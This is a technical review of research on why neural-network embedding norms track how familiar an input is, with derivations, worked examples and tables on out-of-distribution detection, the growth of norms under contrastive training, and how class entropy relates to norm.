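Unfamiliar inputs could lose a little signal at each layer of a deep network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, which lengthens vectors in some directions more than in others. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two coordinates and divides the second by ten. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but after this layer their lengths are 10 and about 6.

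The difference can compound across layers. If each layer passed on 90% as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, only 35% as much would remain after ten layers.

Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. As they increased the rotation or noise, the norm of the signal after multiplication by the weights fell steadily in the later layers, and the effect grew with depth. A smaller share of the signal also lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects.

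These measurements show that weaker alignment and shorter signals occur together, but they don't show that weakening the alignment alone lowers the norm. Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified ReLU network and prove that its output must be small if, at any layer, an input's signal lies almost entirely outside a single direction. Their measurements support the hypothesis that the signals of unfamiliar inputs lie outside that direction, but do not prove it.

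As the input's signal shrinks, the biases account for more of the network's output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, leaving only the biases. The result was close to the best constant prediction, which is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when used for every input. For a classifier, this is the proportion of each class in the training labels.

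The team found that predictions moved towards this constant as inputs became less familiar, across eight datasets that included photographs and product reviews. Some of their networks predicted a number together with a margin of uncertainty. These margins widened for less familiar inputs, so the networks' outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

### When unfamiliar inputs have long embeddings

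By the same mechanism, an unfamiliar input can have a large norm if it triggers many detectors. Kang and colleagues found this with adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network. In a digit classifier, the adversarial images produced larger responses than the originals at every layer measured.

An accidental case came from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces reduced the norm of the signal in one of its layers, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased it. The network also estimated higher ages for the noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

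Natural images can have the same effect when a new category closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently assigns a novel object to a familiar category. The norm depends on how many learned patterns an image contains, and an image of a new sparrow species contains almost all the patterns found in images of known sparrows.

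A picture can also contain both something familiar and something new. If the spaniel and heron photographs are pasted side by side, average pooling gives roughly the mean of their embeddings, (3.5, 1.5, 0, 1.5), with a norm of 4.1. That is almost three times the heron's own norm, so a threshold that catches the heron alone could easily miss it beside the spaniel. Dietterich and Guyer predict that familiarity-based detectors will fail on such pictures, but they excluded images with several objects from their blurring test, and the other two papers don't test this case either.

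In the last case, the norm is large because the input is large. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation, and therefore the norm. Multiplying the heron's input by five would give the embedding (5, 0, 0, 5), whose norm of 7.1 is slightly larger than the spaniel's, although the heron is no more familiar than before. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that fully connected ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, so even with biases, the norm generally keeps growing as the input is scaled up.

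None of the three main papers tests this kind of scaling, and Kang and colleagues' theorem assumes inputs of limited size. The fixed range of pixel values also limits the problem for ordinary photographs, but sensor readings with no upper limit would be riskier.

### Vision transformers and LayerNorm

The argument needs more care in a vision transformer, because its coordinates can be negative and its last step is often a LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. The spaniel's embedding (6, 3, 0, 2) becomes approximately (1.50, 0.12, −1.27, −0.35), and the heron's (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes (1, −1, −1, 1). Both now have length 2, because this step gives every vector a length equal to the square root of its number of coordinates.

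A real LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so DINOv2's norms still vary by about 2%. CLIP's norms vary more because its final linear projection can stretch some directions more than others, giving vectors of equal length different lengths again. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured the widest variation, 7.1%, in SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text.

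This also helps explain why Kang and colleagues still found shrinking signals in networks with LayerNorm between their layers. They measured the signal after multiplication by the next layer's weights, and the length of the result depends on the input vector's direction even when all input vectors have the same length.

Park and colleagues used the same effect to detect unfamiliar images. They trained a small extra network on top of a frozen ViT that ends in a LayerNorm. The Euclidean norm of the extra network's output separated ImageNet from four unfamiliar datasets with an AUROC of 0.80. The ViT's own outputs barely varied in length, so most of this information must have been in their directions. A LayerNorm can therefore remove the norm signal but keep other information that distinguishes unfamiliar images.

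The choice of layer matters in ResNets too. For one ResNet-50, Park and colleagues measured the l1 norm after average pooling and got an AUROC of 0.87 with ImageNet as the familiar set. For another, which had a projection head, they measured it in the head's hidden layer and got only 0.58. Dividing by the number of active units raised the second figure to 0.92. This fits the earlier finding about weak responses, since many of them can add up to a large total even if their average is small. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) also found that the last block is not always the best place to measure the norm.

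The architecture and layer together don't fully determine how embedding norms behave. *Mahalanobis++* found different norm distributions in four ViTs with exactly the same architecture. It also reports that some models violate the assumption that unfamiliar images have smaller norms, and suggests that norm-based methods may need special training.

### The origin and the mean embedding

Researchers sometimes describe unfamiliar embeddings as lying near the "centre" of the space, which can mean either the origin or the mean embedding of familiar images. In a network that ends in ReLU and average pooling, these are different points unless every unit outputs zero for every familiar image.

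Suppose a cat has the embedding (5, 0, 4, 2). The mean of the spaniel and the cat is then (5.5, 1.5, 2, 2), and the distances are as follows:

| Photograph | Distance from the origin | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Cat | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Heron | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The heron's embedding is the closest of the three to the origin and the farthest from the mean, so a rule that flags embeddings near the origin would catch it, but one that flags those near the mean would not.

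CLIP shows a similar pattern. In one CLIP model, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that photographs with larger norms, meaning those farther from the origin, tended to be more similar in direction to the rest of the collection, with a correlation of 0.86. After they rescaled every direction to the same variance, these more typical photographs also tended to lie closer to the mean.

Unfamiliar embeddings may also gather around a point other than the origin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs cluster together, as long as the inputs are not too large. They measure each embedding's distance from the centre of this cluster and treat a short distance as a sign of unfamiliarity. One reason this centre might not be the origin is that the network's biases, which are constants, can produce a nonzero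 output even when an input triggers no detectors.

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method designed to give unfamiliar inputs shorter embeddings. The method makes artificial unfamiliar embeddings by mixing the embeddings of two images from different classes. It then uses an auxiliary part of the network to train these towards a smaller radius than familiar embeddings have, measured from the mean embedding rather than the origin.

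The geometry behind this comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The embeddings of each class gather tightly around their class average, and the class averages spread out evenly at the same distance m from the overall mean. With C classes, mixing two class averages in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives a point at distance

m √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 + 1/(C − 1)))

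from the overall mean. For ten classes and an equal mixture, this is two thirds of m. The mixed point is closer to the mean because it lies between two classes, not because any features are missing. An image that combines strong features of a cat and a dog could therefore have a small radius in BootOOD's sense and still be far from the origin.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless illustrate their results with the plain norm. In their plot, familiar CIFAR-100 images have larger norms than unfamiliar ones, with little overlap. But when they used a norm-based score to detect unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.43 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.92 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. The plot is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-100 AUROC if both use the plain norm. The score may not be the plain norm, since the paper cites Park and colleagues for it, and they recommend dividing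 the norm by the number of active units.

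## Why do norms carry information when the loss sees only normalised embeddings?

A cosine-based loss doesn't depend on embedding norms, so the difference in norm between familiar and unfamiliar images must come from the network's architecture, its starting weights, or the way training updates them. The feature-detector account attributes this difference mainly to the architecture. Another explanation is that each update pushes an embedding at right angles to its current direction, which makes it slightly longer, so the embeddings that training moves most should end up longest. The geometry is correct, and experiments support several of its consequences, but the argument strictly applies only to embeddings that can move independently, which a network's embeddings cannot do.

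### What the loss leaves open

Ahnouch and Elaachak prove a more general result than the rescaling check described earlier, in which random factors left the loss unchanged. If a continuous range of inputs shares each direction, the encoder can be rescaled to give the norms any distribution, unrelated to direction, without changing the loss on any batch. For example, half the embeddings could have norm 1 and half norm 1,000.

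Ahnouch and Elaachak also consider adding a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards a chosen reference distribution. When the combined loss is at its minimum, the norms follow that distribution, however the contrastive loss arranges the directions. Some researchers had earlier derived that contrastive training makes embeddings Gaussian. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the Gaussian norms to the reference distribution assumed in those derivations.

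The theorem compares the loss values of finished encoders. It doesn't imply that training is equally likely to reach all of them. Among encoders with the same loss, which one training reaches depends on the initialization and the path that optimization takes.

Embedding norms can vary by different amounts in encoders that share an architecture and kind of loss but are trained differently. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured three CLIP models with the same ViT architecture and the same kind of loss, trained on different data with different recipes. The standard deviations of the norms were 5.3%, 5.1% and 4.4% of the average, a spread of 17 standard errors.

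Architecture and starting weights can't be the whole explanation either. In the CIFAR swap, the order of the norms reversed when the training data changed, so the updates must matter.

### Each update lengthens the embedding

An embedding z is at an angle φ to its partner, whose direction is the unit vector u. To increase their cosine similarity, training moves z along the gradient, the direction in which the similarity rises fastest.

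Moving z straight outwards or inwards leaves its direction unchanged, and so leaves the cosine unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along z and must be perpendicular to it. Its length follows from how far z has to travel to turn. Turning by a small angle δ moves the tip of z a distance of ||z||δ and raises the cosine by about δ sin φ. The gain per unit of distance is

sin φ / ||z||.

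In full, the gradient is (u − cos φ · z/||z||) / ||z||.

Suppose z = (3, 4) and its partner points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The angle φ between them has cosine 0.96 and sine 0.28. The gradient of the cosine with respect to z is (0.0448, −0.0336). Its dot product with z is zero, and its length is 0.056, which is sin φ divided by the norm of z, or 0.28/5.

Now take one step of size η along this gradient. The old embedding and the step form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new embedding z′ is the long side. By Pythagoras,

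||z′||² = ||z||² + η² sin²φ / ||z||².

The new norm is larger unless z already points directly towards or away from its partner. Squaring both sides and dropping a tiny last term gives a simpler rule for repeated steps:

||z′||⁴ ≈ ||z||⁴ + 2η² sin²φ.

If the angle stays fixed, the fourth power of the norm grows by about the same amount at every step. With η = 0.1, sin φ = 1 and a starting norm of 1, the norm is about 1.32 after 100 steps, 2.14 after 1,000 and 3.77 after 10,000. In practice the angle shrinks as training succeeds, so these figures illustrate the form of the growth but are not estimates of its size.

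Fourth-power growth affects the uncertainty signal in two ways. First, differences in how often training updates an embedding produce much smaller differences in norm, since from a negligible starting norm, reaching twice the norm takes sixteen times as many updates. Second, the starting norm can matter more than all later updates. After 1,000 of the steps above, embeddings that began with norms of 0.2 and 1 have almost the same norm, 2.12 and 2.14, while one that began at 5 has reached 5.04. Large starting norms would therefore preserve whatever differences in norm the untrained network produced.

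Draganov and colleagues trace the result that gradient steps increase the embedding norm to *NormFace*, a 2017 paper on face verification by Wang, Xiang, Cheng and Yuille. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2020) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding for any loss built from the cosine similarities of pairs. The same is true of every scale-invariant loss, because moving an embedding straight outwards doesn't change the loss.

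Draganov and colleagues work out the InfoNCE case. The positive partner attracts an image's embedding z, and every negative repels it, more strongly the more similar it is to z. Each of these forces is perpendicular to z and inversely proportional to its norm, so their sum is too. The force on z when it serves as a negative for another image is also perpendicular to z.

The gradient is also perpendicular to the 2,048-dimensional vector before SimCLR's projection head if the head has no bias terms. With bias terms, the gradient can have a component along the vector, and the norm can grow or shrink.

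### Long embeddings turn slowly

A longer embedding has a smaller gradient, and a perpendicular step of a given length also turns it less. These two effects multiply. In the example, a gradient step with step size 1 turns the embedding (0.6, 0.8) by 15.6° towards its partner, almost the full 16.3° between them. It turns (3, 4), which has the same direction and loss, by only 0.64°.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as an effective learning rate of η/||z||² for ordinary gradient descent. For Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients, it is roughly η/||z||. Draganov and colleagues prove a matching limit, that one step raises the cosine similarity of two embeddings with norm ρ by less than 2η sin²φ/ρ². They call this a "catch-22" because training needs short embeddings to make progress but also lengthens them.

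A simulation moved 500 pairs of vectors directly, with no network, until their average cosine similarity passed 0.999. Large norms delayed this far more than large angles did, except when the two vectors of a pair pointed in nearly opposite directions. Another version of the simulation added a penalty that pulls embeddings towards the origin, to imitate weight decay, the standard practice of shrinking a network's weights slightly at every update. With the weakest penalty reported, pairs that started with norms of 1, 4 and 7 took 64, 526 and 1,080 steps, respectively.

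The team sees the quadratic dependence on the starting norm persisting in these figures, but the measured slowdown is much smaller than quadratic. The second group is 8 times as slow as the first and the third is 17 times as slow, where quadratic slowdown would give 16 and 49. The penalty probably explains the difference, since it shortens the long embeddings during the run.

If training gives an image a long embedding early on, later updates barely change its norm or direction. Draganov and colleagues suggest that this could sometimes be useful, because the embeddings of prototypical images would then stay nearly fixed while other embeddings move into position around them.

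### Dense regions and frequent classes

If every update lengthens an embedding, the inputs that training updates most should have the largest norms. Draganov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four latent classes. For each class, they picked a random centre on a sphere in eleven dimensions and sampled 1,000 points around it. They multiplied the points by a random matrix to get inputs with 64 coordinates, then trained a two-layer ReLU network to recover the original arrangement, using an InfoNCE loss with positive pairs drawn from the same class.

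Embeddings in dense regions, where the tenth-nearest neighbour was close in direction, tended to have larger norms. In another run, about half the samples came from one class, a quarter from the next, then an eighth and a sixteenth. More frequent classes developed larger average norms over training.

The averages stayed between roughly 7 and 8, so an eightfold difference in frequency had only a modest effect. This is expected if the fourth power of the norm grows linearly with the number of updates. If all classes started at 7 and the most frequent one reached 8, a class with an eighth of the updates would reach about 7.15.

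The frequency result follows from the number of updates, but the density result does not. In that run all four classes had the same number of points, and a point in a crowded region was sampled no more often than an isolated one. The team attributes the density result to dense regions receiving the most gradient updates. That can be true only if an update to one point also moves its neighbours, which happens because all the points share the network's weights, an effect missing from the Pythagoras argument.

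Evidence from other encoders is mixed. If dense regions produced long embeddings, an embedding's direction would partly predict its norm, because density depends on direction. *PACE* (2026) reports little sign of this under cosine-based training. In plots of the directions along their main axes of variation, long and short embeddings were thoroughly interspersed in four random subsets of the data. In a model trained with plain dot products, the norm instead changed smoothly across the plot.

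In CLIP, by contrast, Ahnouch and Elaachak found a strong link between the norm of a photograph's embedding and its similarity in direction to the rest of the collection. The mixing in the *PACE* plots could also be partly an effect of the method, because a projection onto a few axes can hide small dense clusters. The correlation between norm and neighbour distance varied widely across the six encoders, so density probably explains much of the norm in some and very little in others.

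### Changing the norms during training

Draganov and colleagues tried three ways of controlling the slowdown in real networks.

Both training recipes already included weight decay. SimCLR's norms kept growing without it, and training collapsed when there was far too much. With suitable amounts, the norms fell gradually and accuracy improved.

Weight decay needs time to act, so the team also used what they call cut-initialisation, dividing all the starting weights by a constant (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam).

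The third method, GradScale, leaves the embeddings unchanged and multiplies each one's gradient by its norm, which cancels the 1/||z|| in the formula. A long embedding still turns more slowly than a short one, but the rate is now inversely proportional to the norm rather than to its square.

The following table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a classifier that takes a vote among an image's 200 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The dash marks GradScale's run on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, because the run failed to converge and reached only 1%. The table has no column for GradScale with SimSiam, which also failed to converge.

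| Training set | SimCLR, default | SimCLR, smaller start | SimCLR, GradScale | SimSiam, default | SimSiam, smaller start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | – | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
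| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
| Flowers, unbalanced | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 39.9 |

The gains are mostly small on balanced data but much larger when some classes are rare, as in the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, whose classes range from 5,000 images down to about 130. Part of the benefit comes from faster training. After 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, SimSiam reached 40.5% with its default settings and 50.2% with its starting weights divided by 8.

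A comparison across methods supports the explanation. Dividing the starting weights by 3 raised accuracy from 38.7% to 43.8% for MoCo v2 and from 54.8% to 58.8% for MoCo v3, both contrastive methods that use cosine similarity. It lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 29.0% for DINO, whose loss Draganov and colleagues describe as not based on cosine similarity. If smaller starting weights helped image encoders in general, DINO should have improved too.

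These experiments test whether norms slow training, not whether unequal growth creates the uncertainty signal. The accuracies use cosine similarity, so they depend only on the embeddings' directions. A five-point gain in accuracy would therefore not show whether the norms had become better or worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

SimCLR networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam ended with an average norm of 81 by default, 2.1 with smaller starting weights and 175 with GradScale, while accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 80.5%. GradScale's large norms fit the geometry, because when steps no longer shrink as the embedding lengthens, the norm's square, rather than its fourth power, grows at a steady rate. In the earlier example, 1,000 steps would then take the norm from 1 to 3.3 rather than 2.1.

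Measuring how well the norm separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 in each of these three networks would be a simple test of the growth explanation. If the explanation is right, the network with smaller starting norms should show a clearer difference between often-updated and rarely updated inputs, because less of the untrained network's arbitrary pattern would remain.

Zhang and colleagues developed an intervention that could provide a sharper test of whether unequal norm growth among training images explains the short embeddings of unfamiliar ones. They noticed that encoders trained on bird and car photographs with a cosine-based loss produced embeddings with widely varying norms, and added a penalty on the squared difference between each norm and the batch average. The penalty evened out the norms and improved results in image retrieval, face recognition and contrastive learning. Since it acts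 only on training images, unfamiliar images could still have shorter embeddings. If they did, unequal growth could not be the main cause, and the feature-detector account would look stronger.

### Smaller steps, less growth

The growth comes from the corner of the right-angled triangle. A sideways step leaves the circle on which the embedding started, and a smaller step stays closer to it. Suppose training takes steps a tenth as large but ten times as many of them, so that the total distance covered is about the same. In the worked example, the result is as follows:

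| Step size | Number of steps | Final norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.14 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.32 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.05 |

The loss gradient is exactly perpendicular to the embedding. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, an embedding that can move freely therefore changes direction but not length. Its norm grows only because training takes finite steps.

Real training uses finite steps, often large ones, so this doesn't refute the growth explanation. But that explanation implies that the signal should depend on the learning rate. If an encoder trained at a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps had norms that separated familiar from unfamiliar images just as well, growth from finite steps could hardly be the main cause. Neither Draganov and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison.

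### Difficult images should grow most

The factor sin²φ causes a worse problem, because it makes an embedding grow faster when it is poorly aligned with its partner. Suppose the embeddings of two altered copies of a clear photograph are 10° apart, while those of a confusing photograph stay 60° apart. At equal norms and step sizes, the fourth power of the confusing image's norm grows 25 times as fast, so its embedding could end up as much as 2.2 times as long.

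The negatives in InfoNCE don't reverse this tendency. The combined push on an embedding is proportional to the gap between its positive partner's direction and the softmax-weighted average direction of all candidates. When the encoder assigns nearly all the probability to the right partner, that average almost coincides with the partner's direction and the gradient almost vanishes. So an image that the encoder matches confidently gets small updates, and its embedding's norm grows little.

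Frequency can't explain the differences in norm within an ordinary training set, because every image appears once per epoch. Free embeddings would therefore have the largest norms for difficult images, but trained networks show the opposite pattern. Draganov and colleagues found that the ten CIFAR-10 images with the largest norms in each class were typical examples, such as ordinary frogs and ships, while the ten with the smallest norms were obscure and hard to identify.

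The order may reflect early training. The embeddings of typical images might receive many consistent gradient updates at the start, when all pairs are poorly aligned, and keep the length they gained. This explanation again depends on images affecting one another, since a typical image is one that resembles many others.

### What shared weights change

Training moves embeddings only indirectly, by changing the weights they all share. Draganov and colleagues observed this effect in SimSiam, where norms shrank even without weight decay, which can't happen when embeddings are optimised directly. They suggest that one set of weights can't lengthen every embedding at once, so different regions of the space compete.

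Average embedding norms also declined gradually during training at SimSiam's default weight decay. Yet an encoder trained with the default settings gave CIFAR-100 images norms averaging only 37% of those of its CIFAR-10 training images. The norms of familiar embeddings can't literally be growing in such a network. At most, updates counteract the general decline for those embeddings.

A simple model shows that this could work. Suppose weight decay shrinks every embedding by a fraction ηλ at each step, and that an embedding receives an update in a fraction f of the steps. Growth and shrinkage balance when

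||z||⁴ = f η sin²φ / (2λ).

Embeddings that are updated more often settle at larger norms, even if all the norms started higher and have been shrinking since. The settled norm scales with the fourth root of update frequency, so an embedding with a sixteenth of the updates settles at half the norm.

For an unseen image, f is zero. No test image ever enters the loss, and an unfamiliar one may not even resemble an image that did. Its norm depends entirely on what the network carries over from its training images. A standard formula describes this transfer. Let x_i be any input, seen or unseen, with embedding z_i, and let g_j be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of training image x_j. Under gradient flow,

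dz_i/dt = −Σⱼ K(x_i, x_j) g_j.

The sum runs over the training images. K is the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how far a weight change made for x_j also moves the embedding of x_i. K changes as the weights change, but the formula is exact at every moment.

If every embedding were free, K would be zero between different inputs, and an unseen image's embedding would never move. In a network, it moves whenever training adjusts weights that it also uses. The squared norm then changes at the rate

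d||z_i||²/dt = −2 Σⱼ z_i · K(x_i, x_j) g_j.

Each g_j is perpendicular to its own z_j, but it need not be perpendicular to z_i, and it may not stay perpendicular after multiplication by K. The argument from Pythagoras therefore no longer holds. Norms can shrink, as they did in SimSiam, and they can grow even when the steps are infinitely small.

If the last layer computes the embedding by multiplying a weight matrix by h, the vector of activations in the layer below, that matrix contributes the identity matrix times h_i · h_j to K. The dot product h_i · h_j measures the overlap between the two inputs' activations. Earlier layers add their own terms. Suppose the four feature detectors from the example in the last section sit just below the embedding. The spaniel (6, 3, 0, 2) and the cat (5, 0, 4, 2) have an overlap of 34, while the spaniel and the heron (1, 0, 0, 1) have an overlap of 8. Through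 the last layer's weights alone, an update made for the spaniel moves the heron's embedding less than a quarter as far as the cat's.

The two explanations are connected because an input that triggers few learned features has little overlap with the training images, so whatever training does to their embeddings has little effect on its own. If training lengthens familiar embeddings, or keeps weight decay from shrinking them, it does much less of this for the heron's embedding.

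It is harder to establish whether training does lengthen embeddings through shared weights. Suppose we have two altered copies of one photograph, and K between them is a positive number k. Training pushes the second copy's embedding towards the first. The same push, when applied to the first embedding through the shared weights, also moves it further out along its own direction. If the two norms are equal, the first embedding's squared norm grows at a rate of 2k sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the embeddings. This growth occurs even when the training steps are infinitesimal.

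Repulsion has the reverse effect. In SimCLR, the other spaniels in a batch count as negatives, and their activations overlap heavily with those of the first spaniel, so pushing them apart should shorten all of their embeddings. The net effect of attraction and repulsion could be to lengthen embeddings or to shorten them. This small model also doesn't fit the one clear observation. SimSiam uses only attraction, so its embeddings should lengthen, but their norms fell. This may be because SimSiam has an extra predictor network and passes gradients through only one branch, or because a single positive number is too crude a substitute for K.

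The transfer to unseen images is also incomplete, and its extent varies between methods. CIFAR-10 test images had norms averaging 93% of the training images' norms in SimCLR but only 72% in SimSiam. More than a quarter of the average norm in that SimSiam encoder therefore depended on having trained on the particular image. In the most extreme case, Park and colleagues' network with random labels, the larger norms for training images didn't carry over to new ones at all.

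Draganov and colleagues leave open whether one can prove a bound linking an embedding's norm to its input's distance from the training data. Such a proof would have to deal with the whole sum over training images. In a small network, researchers could compute that sum during training, separate the contributions of attraction, repulsion and weight decay, and see which of them shortens the embeddings of unfamiliar images.

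## What happens to class entropy as an embedding nears the origin?

Kirchhof and colleagues say that class entropy detects unfamiliar images because embeddings near the origin get nearly equal class probabilities. For a linear softmax classifier without biases, the near-equal probabilities follow directly from the softmax formula. Biases can make the probabilities unequal even near the origin, and a long embedding can also have high entropy if it lies between two classes. By a well-known theorem, scaling up the input to a ReLU network without limit almost always makes the network completely confident, which seems to conflict with their explanation.

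### Entropy falls as the norm grows

Write the embedding as z = r u, where r is its norm and u its direction. The logit for class k is then

r s_k + b_k, with s_k = w_k · u.

Here s_k measures how strongly the embedding's direction favours class k, and b_k is the bias, a constant that the earlier cat-and-dog example left out. At r = 0 only the biases remain, so the prediction is softmax(b), which is uniform only if all the biases are equal.

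Equal biases cancel in the softmax, which leaves p_k = exp(r s_k)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r s_j) over all classes. Taking logarithms gives log p_k = r s_k − log Z, so the entropy is

H = log Z − r E_p[s],

where E_p[s] is the average of the s_k, weighted by the predicted probabilities. As r grows, log Z changes at the rate E_p[s], and E_p[s] changes at the rate Var_p(s), the variance under the same weights. The two E_p[s] terms cancel, leaving

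dH/dr = −r Var_p(s).

A variance can't be negative, so along a fixed direction the entropy keeps falling as the norm grows, unless all classes have equal logits in that direction, in which case the prediction is uniform at every norm.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the same formula for temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a classifier's logits by one number to make it more or less confident. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains a similar proof. Temperature scaling normally uses the same number for every image, whereas the norm sets a separate one for each. The result isn't specific to entropy, since Mattei and Loureiro show that the largest probability, for example, rises steadily as the multiplier grows.

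Suppose a direction has s = (1, 0, −1) for three classes. We compute entropy with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The maximum entropy for three classes is log 3, or about 1.099 nats.

| Norm r | Largest probability | Entropy | Slope dH/dr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.099 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 1.095 | −0.066 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 1.020 | −0.295 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.832 | −0.424 |
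| 2 | 87% | 0.441 | −0.317 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.041 | −0.034 |

The curve is flat at the top because the slope contains the factor r. Near the origin, with K classes, the entropy is approximately

H ≈ log K − (r²/2) Var(s),

where the variance now gives all K classes equal weight. In the example this variance is 2/3, and the approximation gives the correct 1.095 at r = 0.1. At r = 1 it gives 0.765, which is already too low.

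Halving the norm from 2 to 1 raises the entropy by 0.39, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by only 0.01, so entropy barely separates small norms. When all embeddings share a direction, this does not lower the AUROC, because entropy still orders them by norm and the AUROC depends only on order. When directions differ, entropy near the origin ranks embeddings by the norm r times the standard deviation of s. An embedding with half the norm of another but twice the standard deviation of s therefore has nearly the same entropy.

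The curve is also flat at the bottom, where one class has almost all the probability. At r = 20, the largest probability in the example is about two billionths below 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to avoid such rounding by dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy. This made no difference in their ResNet-18s and raised the average AUROC of a fine-tuned EfficientNet from 0.995 to 0.997.

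Whether any of these values of r counts as near the origin depends on the classifier's weights, because doubling every weight vector has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every embedding norm.

### When the biases are unequal

Unequal biases add a term to the entropy, which becomes log Z − r E_p[s] − E_p[b]. Its derivative is

dH/dr = −r Var_p(s) − Cov_p(b, s).

The covariance is negative when the embedding's direction adds more to the logits of classes with low biases. Near r = 0 the variance term almost vanishes, so a negative covariance makes the entropy rise before it falls as r increases.

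Suppose 90% of a classifier's training images are cats and 10% are dogs, and its biases reproduce these proportions at the origin. If the dog bias is 0, the cat bias must be log 9, or about 2.2. Let one image's embedding point towards dog, with s = 1 for dog and s = 0 for cat. A second image's embedding points towards cat, with these values swapped.

| Norm r | Pointing towards dog: probability of dog | Pointing towards dog: entropy | Pointing towards cat: entropy |
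|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.542 | 0.166 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.619 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.219 | 0.006 |

An unfamiliar image whose embedding is exactly at the origin has an entropy of 0.325, while a familiar dog image with an embedding norm of 3 has an entropy of 0.619. A rule that flags high entropy would therefore flag the dog image first. The predicted class also changes from cat to dog as the norm passes 2.2, which can't happen without biases.

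Kang and colleagues found that networks tend to revert to the class proportions of their training data when inputs become unfamiliar. If those proportions are very uneven, the resulting prediction is fairly confident. Entropy computed from the logits without their biases would again fall steadily as the norm grows.

The problem is probably minor in common benchmarks. Pearce and colleagues examined the last layers of several trained classifiers, including ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the biases tended to be small. But both CIFAR datasets have equal numbers of images in every class, so training on them is unlikely to make the biases differ much. A medical classifier trained mostly on healthy patients could easily have larger biases.

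Pearce and colleagues also prove that a smaller norm always lowers the largest probability, however the weight vectors are arranged. Their proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra coordinate of the embedding. Scaling this extended vector would scale the bias too, so the proof covers only classifiers without biases. With biases, a smaller norm can raise the largest probability. In the example above, shrinking the dog embedding's norm from 2.2 to 0 raises it from 50% to 90%.

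### Entropy as an implicit norm score

Without biases, a small enough norm guarantees high entropy. Let D be the largest distance between any two of the classifier's weight vectors. The logits of an embedding with norm r can differ by at most rD, so the largest probability is at most

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−rD)).

With the weight vectors (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, D is about 1.41. If an embedding has norm 0.1, neither class can then get a probability above 53.5%, whatever the embedding's direction. The class entropy is therefore close to its maximum, which is why entropy can act as an implicit norm score.

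An embedding with a large norm can still have high entropy. The embedding (7, 7) has a norm of 9.9, but its logits are equal, so its entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. The embedding (2, 0) has a norm of 2, gives cat a probability of 88%, and has an entropy of 0.365. So (2, 0) is less familiar by norm, even though (7, 7) is more uncertain by entropy.

Confidence between two classes depends on how far the embedding is from the decision boundary, where their logits are equal. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) plots this distance separately from the embedding's distance to the origin. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so an embedding can't be farther from a boundary than from the origin. But it can be far from the origin and still on a boundary, as (7, 7) is when the boundary is the line x = y.

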